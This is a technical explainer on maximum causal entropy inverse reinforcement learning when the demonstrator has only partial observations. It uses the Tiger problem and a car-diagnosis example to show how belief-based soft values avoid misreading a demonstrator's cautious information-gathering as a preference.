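# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning under partial observability

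## Inferring a reward from someone who cannot see the whole situation

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from a record of what they did. A reward represents what they want. It is a number attached to each situation and action, and a person or machine tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. The problem is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour.

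A mechanic trying to find out why a car won't start can test a part, which reveals whether it works, or replace it. Each action costs the owner money, earns the mechanic money and takes time. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes three aims the mechanic might have: to keep the owner's bill down, to get through an overbooked day, or to make money. Someone who reads the job sheet afterwards has to infer the aim from the list of tests and replacements alone.

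The goals we infer from a mechanic's repairs should depend a good deal on what the mechanic knew. Replacing a battery that worked looks like padding the bill, but an honest mechanic might have done the same if the battery was old and a test would have cost nearly as much as a new one. Running three tests before the first repair could be fussiness, or it could be the cheapest way to find a fault that nobody can see.

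The mechanic is the demonstrator, and whoever reads the job sheet is the learner. Here, the demonstrator acts on incomplete information, and the learner has to allow for that. The maximum causal entropy method models the demonstrator as someone who picks better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes makes mistakes.

How much a mistake in an inferred reward matters depends on what the reward is for. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes imitation, where a wrong reward does no harm if it helps copy the expert, from learning what a person actually prefers, where the goal is to get the reward right. Inverse reinforcement learning already works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from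 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

### States, histories and beliefs

The Markov decision process is the standard model of a decision problem that unfolds over time. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The decision-maker wants a large total reward, either over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon T, or over infinitely many steps, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ below 1. The decision-maker always knows the current state.

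A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that last assumption. After each action the decision-maker receives an observation o, drawn from a set O with probability P(o | s′, a). The observation may give a lot of information about the new state or hardly any. For the mechanic, the hidden state is which parts work, and the observations are test results and whether the engine starts.

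The history, h, consists of all the observations and actions up to the present decision. It gets longer with every step, which makes it awkward to plan with, so it is usually replaced by the belief, b, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that if the decision-maker computes the belief using a correct account of how the world changes and how observations arise, the history adds no further information about the current state.

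Bayes' rule turns an old belief b into a new one b′ after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum moves the old belief forward through the action. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states that would have made the observation likely and lowers the rest, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, the third of which is a recognisable goal. A robot starts in one of the other three, each equally likely, and tries to go east. The move works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west. If a wall blocks it, it stays where it is. If the robot then doesn't see the goal, its belief in cells one, two and four changes from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

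### The Tiger problem

A smaller puzzle shows what partial information does to behaviour. A player stands in front of two closed doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other a prize, and at the start each arrangement is equally likely. The player has three actions: open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the prize door earns 10 and opening the tiger's door costs 100. Listening costs 1 and leaves the tiger where it is, and the player hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85 and from the wrong side with probability 0.15. As soon as the player opens a door the game starts again, with the tiger behind a random door. (The observation that follows an opened door is a coin toss and carries no information.)

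*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, set out an early version of the game without fixed rewards, and the 1998 paper supplied the numbers. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds explicit beliefs to language models that plan, still uses the game with those numbers as one of its test environments.

The player starts with belief 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, listens, hears a growl from the left, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose the player listens once in each of 1,000 games. In 500 the tiger is on the left, and 425 of those produce a growl from the left. In the other 500 the tiger is on the right, and 75 of those produce the same growl. The tiger is therefore on the left in 425 of the 500 games with this growl, so the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.85. A second growl from the left would raise it to about 0.97. If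 the second growl came from the right instead, the belief would return to 0.5, because it depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than the other.

| Lead of left growls over right growls | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

With a single decision left, opening a door beats listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, so one growl isn't enough. With two or three decisions left, listening is the best first move, whatever the player believes. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, over an endless run with discounting, a player who starts knowing nothing does best to listen until they have heard two more growls from one side than from the other, and then open the door on the other side.

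Another test used a player with worse hearing. If growls come from the correct side only 65% of the time, the best rule is to wait for a lead of five growls on one side. The player now spends far longer at the doors, even though the rewards haven't changed. A learner who sees someone wait for a lead of five can't tell from the waiting alone whether that person dreads tigers or just hears badly.

### Why entropy comes in

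In most work on the inverse problem, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a). The features f are measurable properties of states and actions, such as the cost of a test or the minutes it takes, and the learner has to find the weights θ. Expected total reward is then θ times the expected feature totals, so any policy (any rule for choosing actions) that matches the demonstrator's expected feature totals also earns the demonstrator's expected total reward, whatever the true weights are.

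Many policies can match the demonstrator's averages. If a mechanic averages two tests before each repair, one matching policy always runs two tests, and another runs either one or three with equal probability. The reward weights are also ambiguous, because if they are all zero, every policy is optimal and every record fits. Ziebart and colleagues add that usually no truly optimal policy reproduces the demonstrator's averages, because real behaviour is noisy, while many randomised policies do.

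The principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, selects the most uncertain distribution among those that fit the known facts. If the only known fact is that a mechanic runs two tests on average, and nothing limits the number of tests, the maximum entropy choice is a mechanic who stops with probability one third before each possible test. Always running exactly two tests would also fit the average, but it assumes a regularity for which there is no evidence. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, when an adversary may choose the true behaviour from everything that matches the features.

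Causal entropy adds up only the uncertainty in each action, given the information available when the demonstrator chose it. The entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the world. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximising trajectory entropy therefore favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

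Here is the 2010 model for a demonstrator who sees the state. Choose the policy that maximises

H(A || S) = E[ −Σ_t log P(a_t | s_1…s_t, a_1…a_{t−1}) ]

subject to the condition that its expected feature totals equal the averages in the record, with P(s′ | s, a) known. The solution works backwards from the last step, after which V is zero:

Q_t(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)

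P_t(a | s) = exp( Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) )

The weights θ are the multipliers that enforce the matching condition. Replacing the log-sum in the second line with a maximum gives ordinary planning for an optimal agent, which is why V and Q are called soft values. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the modelled demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time. A temperature λ controls how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. With it, V becomes λ log Σ_a exp(Q/λ), choice probabilities become proportional to exp(Q/λ), and the demonstrator becomes optimal as λ falls to zero.

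Economists reached nearly the same formulas in a different way. Rawat and Rust show that the model closely matches one long used in econometrics, in which people do choose the best action but respond partly to things the observer can't see. Under either interpretation of the randomness, the demonstrator sees the whole state s.

### Treating a listener as someone who can see

What happens if a learner fits this model to the Tiger problem, on the false assumption that the player can see the tiger?

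The player in this example is a good one who always waits for a lead of two before opening a door. The player listens about 2.7 times per opened door and chooses the right door 97% of the time. In a long record, roughly 73% of the actions are listens, 26% open the prize door and just under 1% open the tiger's door. The learner has three features, one to count each of these outcomes.

If the player could see the tiger, the two states would be mirror images, and the rest of the game would be worth the same whatever the player did now. Only immediate rewards would then affect the choice, and at λ = 1 the model gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. To match the record, the reward for listening must exceed the reward for the prize by log(2.68 / 0.97), or about 1, whereas the true difference is −11. A different temperature rescales the inferred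 difference but can't change its sign.

The learner therefore mistakes the player's caution for a preference for listening over winning, and a machine trained to maximise the inferred reward would listen for ever. The fitted model also predicts badly. It gives the player a 26% chance of going straight to the prize on the first move, when the player doesn't yet know where the prize is. More data won't help, because the model assumes a demonstrator who sees everything. Information is worthless to such a demonstrator, so the model can explain giving up reward to get it only as pleasure or error. Cassandra and colleagues describe the same problem in planning, where a planner that assumes it will see the state from the next step onward never acts to gain information. The remedy is to model the player as choosing on the basis of what they have heard, for instance with soft values over beliefs.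 *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* (Delecki, Wray and colleagues, 2024) computes such values for this game.

False beliefs cause similar problems in everyday settings. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider a person who takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe in a town whose noodle shop is closed. If the person thought the noodle shop was open, they may have taken the detour because they wanted noodles. If they knew it was closed, the detour needs another explanation, such as a wish to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop. The route is the same in both cases, but a learner that assumes the person has full knowledge will never consider that they wanted noodles.

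Conversely, the demonstrator may have seen more than the record contains. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If blood pressure is missing from the data, the standard method may infer a reward that favors B, which makes the doctors appear to be wrong 25% of the time. The paper distinguishes this from partial observability, where the demonstrator also lacks the information.

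*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) argues that hidden states can make the learner's job easier, and the Tiger problem supports this. An optimal player who can see the tiger opens the prize door whether the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 100 or 5, so the learner cannot infer the penalty from this player's choices. Given a prize of 10 and a penalty of 1 for listening, a player who has heard one growl and has one decision left opens a door only if the tiger penalty is less than about 63. If this player listens instead, the learner can infer that the penalty is at least about 63.

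Laidlaw and Russell prove a general version for single yes-or-no decisions. An optimal decision-maker acts once the probability that acting is right passes a threshold, which equals the relative cost of acting wrongly. The learner estimates this threshold from where the decisions flip. Estimating it to within ε takes a number of decisions proportional to 1/(p·ε), where p measures how often cases fall close to the threshold. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no amount of data will reveal the cost. Laidlaw and Russell expect similar results for sequences of decisions in POMDPs but do not prove them.

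## Conditioning actions on observations instead of states

The learner who misread the Tiger player modelled the player's choices as depending on where the tiger was. The usual statement of the maximum causal entropy principle also conditions actions on states. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, "causal" means that each action depends on past states and never on future ones. If the demonstrator can't see the states, the model has to condition actions on observations instead.

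Let o_t be the last thing the demonstrator learns before choosing action a_t. (In the Tiger problem o_1 is empty, because the player acts before hearing anything.) The history h_t then contains the observations o_1…o_t and the actions a_1…a_{t−1}. The model assumes perfect recall, which means that the demonstrator forgets nothing that still matters. The probability of the actions, causally conditioned on the observations, is

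P(A || O) = Π_t P(a_t | o_1…o_t, a_1…a_{t−1}) = Π_t P(a_t | h_t)

and the causal entropy is the expected value of its negative logarithm:

H(A || O) = E[ −log P(A || O) ] = Σ_t H(A_t | O_1…O_t, A_1…A_{t−1})

With a single bar, P(A | O), every factor would contain the whole sequence o_1…o_T, including what the demonstrator learned only after acting.

The double-bar notation comes from information theory. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea behind it to Hans Marko, who studied two-way communication in the 1960s. James Massey gave the theory its present form in 1990 and used it to study channels with feedback, in which the sender learns what the receiver got before choosing the next symbol. A demonstrator in a POMDP is in much the same position as that sender, because each action affects the next observation, which in turn affects the next action.

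Causal conditioning splits this traffic into its two directions:

P(A, O) = P(A || O) · P(O || A), where P(O || A) = Π_t P(o_t | o_1…o_{t−1}, a_1…a_{t−1})

The first factor is the demonstrator's policy and the second is the world's response to it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Here the policy is the unknown process, and the learner chooses the probabilities P(a_t | h_t) to

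maximise H(A || O)

subject to E[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] = the demonstrator's average feature totals,

and Σ_a P(a | h) = 1 for every history h,

given P(O || A).

The last line prevents the learner from explaining the recorded behavior by changing how the environment works. A Tiger player who finds the prize unusually often must have waited for more growls or interpreted them better, because the growls' accuracy is fixed in the model.

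### Summing out the hidden state

A POMDP doesn't come with P(O || A) written down, so the learner has to work out the probability of each next observation. The belief b, computed from the history h, is enough to do it:

P(o′ | h, a) = Σ_s Σ_s′ P(o′ | s′, a) P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) gives the same formula for the case where the observation depends only on the new state. For example, a Tiger player might hear one growl from the left and listen again. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, in which case the player hears the next growl from the left 85% of the time. It is on the right with probability 0.15, in which case the player mishears the growl as coming from the left 15% of the time. The player therefore hears the next growl from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.

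Features get the same treatment. The learner replaces f(s, a) by its average under the belief,

f̄(h, a) = Σ_s b(s) f(s, a)

so that opening the right door after one growl from the left counts as 0.85 of a prize and 0.15 of a tiger. If the record doesn't contain the true states, the learner scores the demonstrator's actions in this way too. Over many runs the totals come out the same as if the learner had used the true states, provided that the beliefs are correct. Ziebart and colleagues use both substitutions in their work on diagnosis. Once the learner has made them, the hidden states are gone and the history does the job that the state did before.

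Neither quantity depends on the demonstrator's policy. To see why, write out the probability of a run in full, hidden states included:

P(s_1) P(o_1 | s_1) · Π_k P(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k) P(o_{k+1} | s_{k+1}, a_k) · Π_k P(a_k | h_k)

We compute the belief by comparing all the paths of hidden states that are consistent with one history. The last product contains no states, so it is the same for every path and cancels. If a reckless player and a cautious one have both listened twice and heard the same two growls, they should have the same belief, and they face the same odds for the next growl. Their policies affect only how often they reach that history.

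*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) includes this condition in its diagram of a POMDP, where the action depends on earlier observations and actions and has no link from the states. The condition also keeps the optimisation manageable because, with P(O || A) fixed, expected features are linear and the causal entropy is concave in the products P(A || O). Ziebart and colleagues call the problem convex in this sense. Gleave and Toyer describe the version with visible states as not convex in general because they treat the separate action probabilities, which are multiplied together, as the unknowns.

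### When the demonstrator has inside information

If the demonstrator knows something about the state that isn't in h, the last product contains P(a_k | h_k, s_k). This probability differs from one path of states to another, so the product no longer cancels.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give a minimal example in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens a box, so every opened box in the record of these choices contains the prize. A learner who estimates the outcomes of actions from this record will conclude that opening box 1 yields the prize with probability 1, and likewise for box 2, although the probability is one half for anyone who hasn't been told where the prize is.

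Ortega and colleagues call the resulting mistake a delusion. A machine that imitates the expert picks a box at random, then treats its own choice as evidence that the prize is inside. They correct this by treating the machine's actions as interventions, which are not evidence about the state before the action. The Bayesian belief update already treats actions this way, since it has no term for the probability that the demonstrator would choose the action.

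A learner who starts from a correct model of the boxes avoids the delusion but can still misread the expert. If the learner counts the prizes the expert actually found, the average is one per run. No policy without the tip can average more than half a prize, so none satisfies the matching condition. If the learner instead scores each choice by its belief, opening either box counts as half a prize and half a frog. Every set of weights then fits the record equally well, so the learner can't tell whether the expert likes prizes or frogs.

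According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), an imitator does little harm by treating its own actions as evidence about the hidden factor if most of the information about that factor comes from how the world behaves. The harm is large if most of the information comes from the expert's choices, as it does when a perfectly consistent expert acts in a noisy world.

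Benac and colleagues try to measure how much information decision-makers may have had that is missing from the record. They first fit an ordinary maximum causal entropy reward to the recorded data and hold it fixed. They then give each episode, such as one patient's treatment, its own adjustment to the reward, and look for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions near-optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the doctors knew a lot that was not recorded, though they don't show what it was. This interpretation assumes the doctors are competent, since the same adjustments could instead reflect their errors.

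### Three entropies for one decision

In a modified version of the Tiger game, the player hears exactly one growl, must then open a door, and sees what is behind it. The only choice is which door to open. The table compares players who differ in how often they open the door away from the growl. Entropies are in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Opens the door away from the growl | H(A \| O) | H(A \|\| O) | H(A \|\| S) |
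|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 90% of the time | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 50% of the time | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column measures how unpredictable the player is to someone who heard the same growl. It is the only one of the three based on the same information the player has.

Ordinary conditional entropy, H(A | O), also uses what the player found after acting. The player in the bottom row ignores the growl and tosses a coin. If the growl came from the left and the player then found the prize, the prize was probably on the right, so there is an 85% chance that the player opened the right-hand door. The uncertainty about the player's action falls from 1 bit to 0.61, even though the player had no idea which door hid the prize. It falls only because H(A | O) includes what the player found after choosing.

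One way to repair a model built on ordinary conditioning is to average over the future observations that the demonstrator hadn't yet seen. Ziebart and colleagues tested this repair under the name "latent CRF" (a conditional random field, a standard model for labelling sequences) and found that it distorts the value of risky actions. In place of the average value of what might follow, the model uses

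log Σ_o′ P(o′ | h, a) exp V(h, a, o′)

For a player with one decision left who has heard nothing, opening a door has an average reward of −45, so listening, with a reward of −1, is far better. But the formula above gives opening a door a value of log(0.5·e^10 + 0.5·e^−100), or about 9.3, so the modelled player almost always opens one. It's as if the player could choose to find the prize, with 0.7 (the negative logarithm of one half) subtracted from the reward.

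Ziebart and colleagues compared maximum causal entropy with a latent CRF on a chase game in which every agent sees the full state, so the comparison tests how the models treat the direction of time, not how they handle partial information. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid. Each agent's moves succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, and it received a reward between -1 and 1 for sharing a square with each other agent. In each of six settings, the models learned from five runs of 40 steps and predicted a sixth. Maximum causal entropy consistently predicted the agents' moves better than the latent CRF.

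H(A || S), the last column of the table, conditions on where the tiger really is. The player in the top row always trusts the growl, so nothing about the choice is random once the growl is known. Someone who knows only the tiger's position sees this player open the prize door 85% of the time and the tiger's door 15% of the time. The entropy is

−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15 ≈ 0.61 bits

All of the randomness in the player's actions comes from noise in their hearing, but the causal entropy H(A || S) counts it as if it were randomness in their choices.

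This quantity can never be smaller than H(A || O) if the demonstrator's actions depend on the states only through the observations. At each step,

H(A_t | O_1…O_t, A_1…A_{t−1})

= H(A_t | S_1…S_t, O_1…O_t, A_1…A_{t−1})

≤ H(A_t | S_1…S_t, A_1…A_{t−1})

The second line equals the first because the states don't help predict the next action once the history is known. The third line drops the observations, which can't reduce entropy on average. Summing over the steps gives H(A || O) ≤ H(A || S). The two are equal if the states and actions determine what the demonstrator observes, as they do when the demonstrator sees the state itself. The inequality can reverse if the demonstrator has inside information. For the expert with the two boxes, H(A || S) is zero and H(A || O) is one bit.

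Whether the learner maximises H(A || S) or H(A || O) can change the policy it learns. Suppose a person chooses between two equally good doors by checking whether the last digit of a clock is odd or even. If the digit has nothing to do with the state, H(A || S) is 1 bit, the maximum, although the person follows a fixed rule. H(A || O) is zero, and a learner that maximises it will choose each door with equal probability, whatever the digit. Even some work on POMDPs defines causal entropy with the true states, including *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023).

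### The worst-case guarantee

The guarantee of Ziebart and colleagues is that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss. With observations in place of states, the predictor commits to probabilities P(a_t | h_t), the adversary picks the true behaviour P̃(A || O) from everything that matches the features, and the loss is

E_P̃[ −log P(A || O) ]

which is large when the demonstrator often does things that the predictor thought unlikely. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, credits the underlying link between entropy and worst-case loss to Grünwald and Dawid, who published it in 2003.

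Log loss determines how fast a gambler's money can grow when betting on a prediction. Suppose the bet is at even odds on which door the always-trusting player will open. A gambler who heard the growl can double their money every game. A gambler who knows where the tiger is, but not what the player heard, can multiply it by about 1.31 per game in the long run. One who knows neither can only break even. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) treats the reduction in uncertainty, here H(A) − H(A || O), as the amount of information about the actions supplied by observations that arrive in time to be used.

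Ziebart and colleagues state their theorem for states, but their conditions are only that the side information arrives step by step from a known process and that the predictor uses nothing that hasn't arrived yet. Observations meet both conditions once the learner has summed out the hidden states. A direct check is also possible. Let P* be the maximum causal entropy policy. It has the same form as in the model with visible states, with histories in place of states:

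log P*(a | h) = θ·f̄(h, a) + Σ_o′ P(o′ | h, a) V(h, a, o′) − V(h)

Add this up over a run and average over any behaviour that the adversary may choose. The expected next value at one step cancels against the value subtracted at the following step, which leaves

E_P̃[ −log P*(A || O) ] = E[ V(h_1) ] − θ·E_P̃[ Σ_t f̄(h_t, a_t) ]

The first term depends only on how the world begins. The second is the same for every behaviour on the adversary's list, because they all have the same feature averages. This predictor's loss is therefore the same whichever behaviour the adversary picks, and it equals the causal entropy of P*. If the adversary picks P*, any other predictor has a higher loss, because log loss is lowest for a predictor that uses the true probabilities. No predictor can therefore have a smaller worst-case loss.

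The cancellation works only if P(o′ | h, a) is correct for every behaviour on the list. It fails if the demonstrator has information the learner lacks, or if the learner's model of the world is wrong. The theorem also assumes exact feature averages, but a short record gives only rough estimates. Ziebart and colleagues suggest letting the model match them approximately, which amounts to a penalty on the weights. Even with exact averages, the guarantee applies only to predictions of what the demonstrator will do, not to whether θ is what the demonstrator wants.

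### Testing the model on a car that won't start

The mechanic from the start of this report comes from an experiment that Ziebart and colleagues call "inverse diagnostics". The car is represented by a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the condition of each part depends on the parts that feed into it. Heckerman and colleagues published the network in 1994 for work on troubleshooting. Every variable is either working or not working, except the age of the battery. The probability that the battery has failed rises exponentially with its age. The other links are deterministic, and a component fails if any part that feeds into it fails.

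The mechanic's tests and repairs determine which parts of the hidden state become observable, and repairing one component may also restore the components that depend on it. The learner is given the network and three features of each action (the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time), and must find the features' weights. It maximises H(A || O) over policies that can use the full history of tests and repairs.

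The mechanics were simulated. Ziebart and colleagues fixed a set of weights and computed the optimal policy, including the expected future value of every action. At each step they added Gaussian noise to these values and had the mechanic take the action with the highest noisy value. Such a mechanic usually acts sensibly and is most likely to make a mistake when two actions are almost equally good. For each run they drew a new set of faults from the network, keeping only cars whose engines wouldn't start, and let the mechanic work until the car ran.

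The maximum causal entropy model was compared with a Markov model that uses no information about cars or motives. The Markov model predicts each action in proportion to how often it has occurred before, with small artificial counts added so that no action has zero probability. The models were evaluated on the share of actions they predicted wrongly and on perplexity, which grows with log loss. The maximum causal entropy model did better on both measures at every training set size, even with a tenth as much training data as the Markov model. Its error rate soon fell to the lowest level that the mechanics' randomness allowed.

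The advantage with little data isn't surprising, because the Markov model has to learn the mechanic's habits from repeated examples, whereas the maximum causal entropy model is given a description of how the car works and has three numbers to estimate. It is more impressive that the model predicted the simulated mechanics well even though they didn't quite fit its assumptions. Gaussian noise doesn't produce exactly the exponential choice rule, and the mechanics planned as if they would never slip, while soft values allow for future slips.

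The experiment is weaker evidence for conditioning on observations. Ziebart and colleagues didn't test a version that assumed the mechanic could see every fault, so the results don't separate the benefit of modelling the mechanic's ignorance from the benefit of knowing the network. They also report how well the model predicted actions but not how close its weights came to the ones that generated the data, and judging whether the mechanic was honest requires knowing the weights.

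## Soft values over histories and over beliefs

To model a mechanic or a Tiger player, the learner needs a probability for every action after every possible history. These probabilities depend on one another because the demonstrator's current action affects which histories can come later. The learner can still find them one decision at a time by working backward from the last decision, which has nothing after it.

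### Working backwards through the histories

Suppose the learner has settled on some weights θ. Each action then has an expected reward after each history:

r̄(h, a) = θ·f̄(h, a) = Σ_s b(s) r(s, a)

The weights are the multipliers of the matching condition, so the policy that solves the learner's problem also maximises

E[ Σ_t r̄(h_t, a_t) ] + λ H(A || O)

With one decision left, the learner only has to choose the probabilities p(a) that make Σ_a p(a) [ r̄(h, a) − λ log p(a) ] as large as possible. The reward term favours putting everything on the best action, and the entropy term favours spreading the choice. An earlier decision poses the same problem, except that the learner adds the value of what follows to the immediate reward:

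Q_t(h, a) = r̄(h, a) + Σ_o P(o | h, a) V_{t+1}(h, a, o)

V_t(h) = λ log Σ_a exp( Q_t(h, a) / λ )

P_t(a | h) = exp( ( Q_t(h, a) − V_t(h) ) / λ )

To check that these probabilities are the best possible, compare them with any other probabilities p(a) after the same history. The last line says that Q_t(h, a) = V_t(h) + λ log P_t(a | h), and substituting this gives

Σ_a p(a) [ Q_t(h, a) − λ log p(a) ] = V_t(h) − λ Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / P_t(a | h) )

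The sum on the right is the relative entropy of p with respect to P_t. It is zero if p equals P_t and positive otherwise, so no p does better than V_t(h). The learner can treat each history separately because a demonstrator with perfect recall never confuses two histories and the policy can't change how observations arise.

V_t(h) is therefore the expected reward from time t onward plus λ times the expected entropy of the choices still to come. Ziebart and colleagues first derive the policy in this unrolled form, then replace it with the recursion, which is easier to compute. The unrolled form shows that the modelled demonstrator favours actions that earn high reward and actions that leave several decent options open afterwards.

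Computing soft values over histories soon becomes impractical. In the Tiger problem, three actions and two possible observations multiply the number of histories by six at every step, so there are about 60 million after ten steps.

### Why the belief is enough

Many of those histories differ in ways that shouldn't matter. A player who has heard growls from the left, the right and the left again has the same belief about where the tiger is as one who has heard a single growl from the left. The model gives both players the same action probabilities if they have the same number of decisions left.

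The proof also works backwards. After the last decision V is zero for every history, so there it depends on nothing at all. Now suppose that V_{t+1} depends on the history only through the belief. The current belief b determines the expected reward Σ_s b(s) r(s, a) and the probability of each next observation. It also determines the next soft value, because Bayes' rule computes the next belief b′ from b, a and o alone. So Q_t depends on the history only through b, and V_t and P_t are computed from Q_t. The same argument then covers the decision before, and so on back to the start. In terms of beliefs the recursion is

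Q_t(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) r(s, a) + Σ_o P(o | b, a) V_{t+1}(b′)

V_t(b) = λ log Σ_a exp( Q_t(b, a) / λ )

P_t(a | b) = exp( ( Q_t(b, a) − V_t(b) ) / λ )

*Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) proves the same result by the same kind of induction. It starts from the economists' model, in which the randomness lies in rewards the learner can't see, and arrives at the same choice rule.

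The optimisation allowed any policy over full histories, without assuming that the demonstrator uses beliefs, and the best policy depended only on the belief. There can be far fewer beliefs than histories. Ten listens in a row can produce 1,024 different sequences of growls but only 11 different beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many more growls came from the left than from the right.

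The induction fails if something in the history affects future rewards or observations without showing up in the belief. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of delayed observations and delayed action effects. A feature that depends on earlier steps causes the same failure. If the mechanic's customer objects to paying for the same test twice, the learner has to know which tests the mechanic has already run, which the belief about the car's parts may not show. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state.

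The result can also be tested against recorded behavior. If players with the same growl totals behave differently depending on whether they heard a left growl just now or two growls ago, they aren't acting on the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives them.

### When there is no last decision

With no fixed end, the learner has nowhere to start working backwards. Discounting solves this. The time index disappears and the value of the future shrinks by γ at each step:

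Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V(b′)

V(b) = λ log Σ_a exp( Q(b, a) / λ )

V now appears on both sides, so the learner can start from any guess for V, put it into the first line, compute a new V from the second, and repeat. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d at every belief. Their averages over the next observation then differ by at most d, so the Q-values differ by at most γd. Adding the same amount to every Q-value raises the log-sum by exactly that amount, and adding less to some of them raises it by less. The new versions of V therefore also differ by at most γd.

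An operation that shrinks all differences like this is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. Chang and colleagues prove this for Q-values over beliefs, and *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves it for a whole family of entropy-like bonuses when the state is visible. At γ = 0.95, about 45 rounds reduce the largest error to a tenth. The argument assumes that the learner updates V at every belief, of which there are infinitely many.

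The recursion discounts the entropy along with the reward. Gleave and Toyer define causal entropy with the discount built in, so that randomness in later actions counts for less. If the learner discounted only the rewards, the effective temperature at step t would be λ/γ^t, and the modelled demonstrator would become increasingly erratic over time.

### Two decisions in front of the doors

The Tiger player has two decisions left and a temperature of λ = 10. Dividing all rewards by 10 and setting λ = 1 gives the same policy, because the choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of Q to λ. A learner therefore can't distinguish strong preferences with erratic choices from weak preferences with steadier ones. After the rescaling, the prize is worth 1, the tiger −10 and a listen −0.1.

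With one decision left, the Q-values are just expected rewards. For a player who has heard nothing, each door is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, and

V(0.5) = log( e^−0.1 + 2e^−4.5 ) = log( 0.905 + 0.022 ) ≈ −0.076

For a player who has heard one growl from the left, the right door is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−10) = −0.65 and the left door −8.35, so

V(0.85) = log( e^−0.1 + e^−0.65 + e^−8.35 ) ≈ log 1.427 ≈ 0.356

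Here are the choices that follow, with one decision left:

| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Soft value | Listen | Open the right door | Open the left door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.076 | 0.976 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.85 | 0.356 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 0.0002 |

Now go back one decision. The player has heard nothing. Listening costs 0.1 and leads to a belief of 0.85 in one door or the other, which are equally good positions, so

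Q(listen) = −0.1 + 0.356 = 0.256

Opening a door is worth −4.5, after which the tiger moves to a random door and the player is back at a belief of 0.5:

Q(either door) = −4.5 − 0.076 = −4.576

The player therefore listens with probability e^0.256 / ( e^0.256 + 2e^−4.576 ), or about 0.98. If the growl comes from the left, the player listens again with probability 0.63 and opens the right door with probability 0.37.

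The earlier learner, which assumed the player could see the tiger, had to explain listening as rewarding in itself. Here listening has its true negative reward, and the model still predicts it almost every time. With one decision left, however, the model gives a probability of 0.37 to opening a door after a single growl, which an optimal player would never do. At this temperature, a loss of 0.55 (5.5 in the original rewards) is too small to make the error rare.

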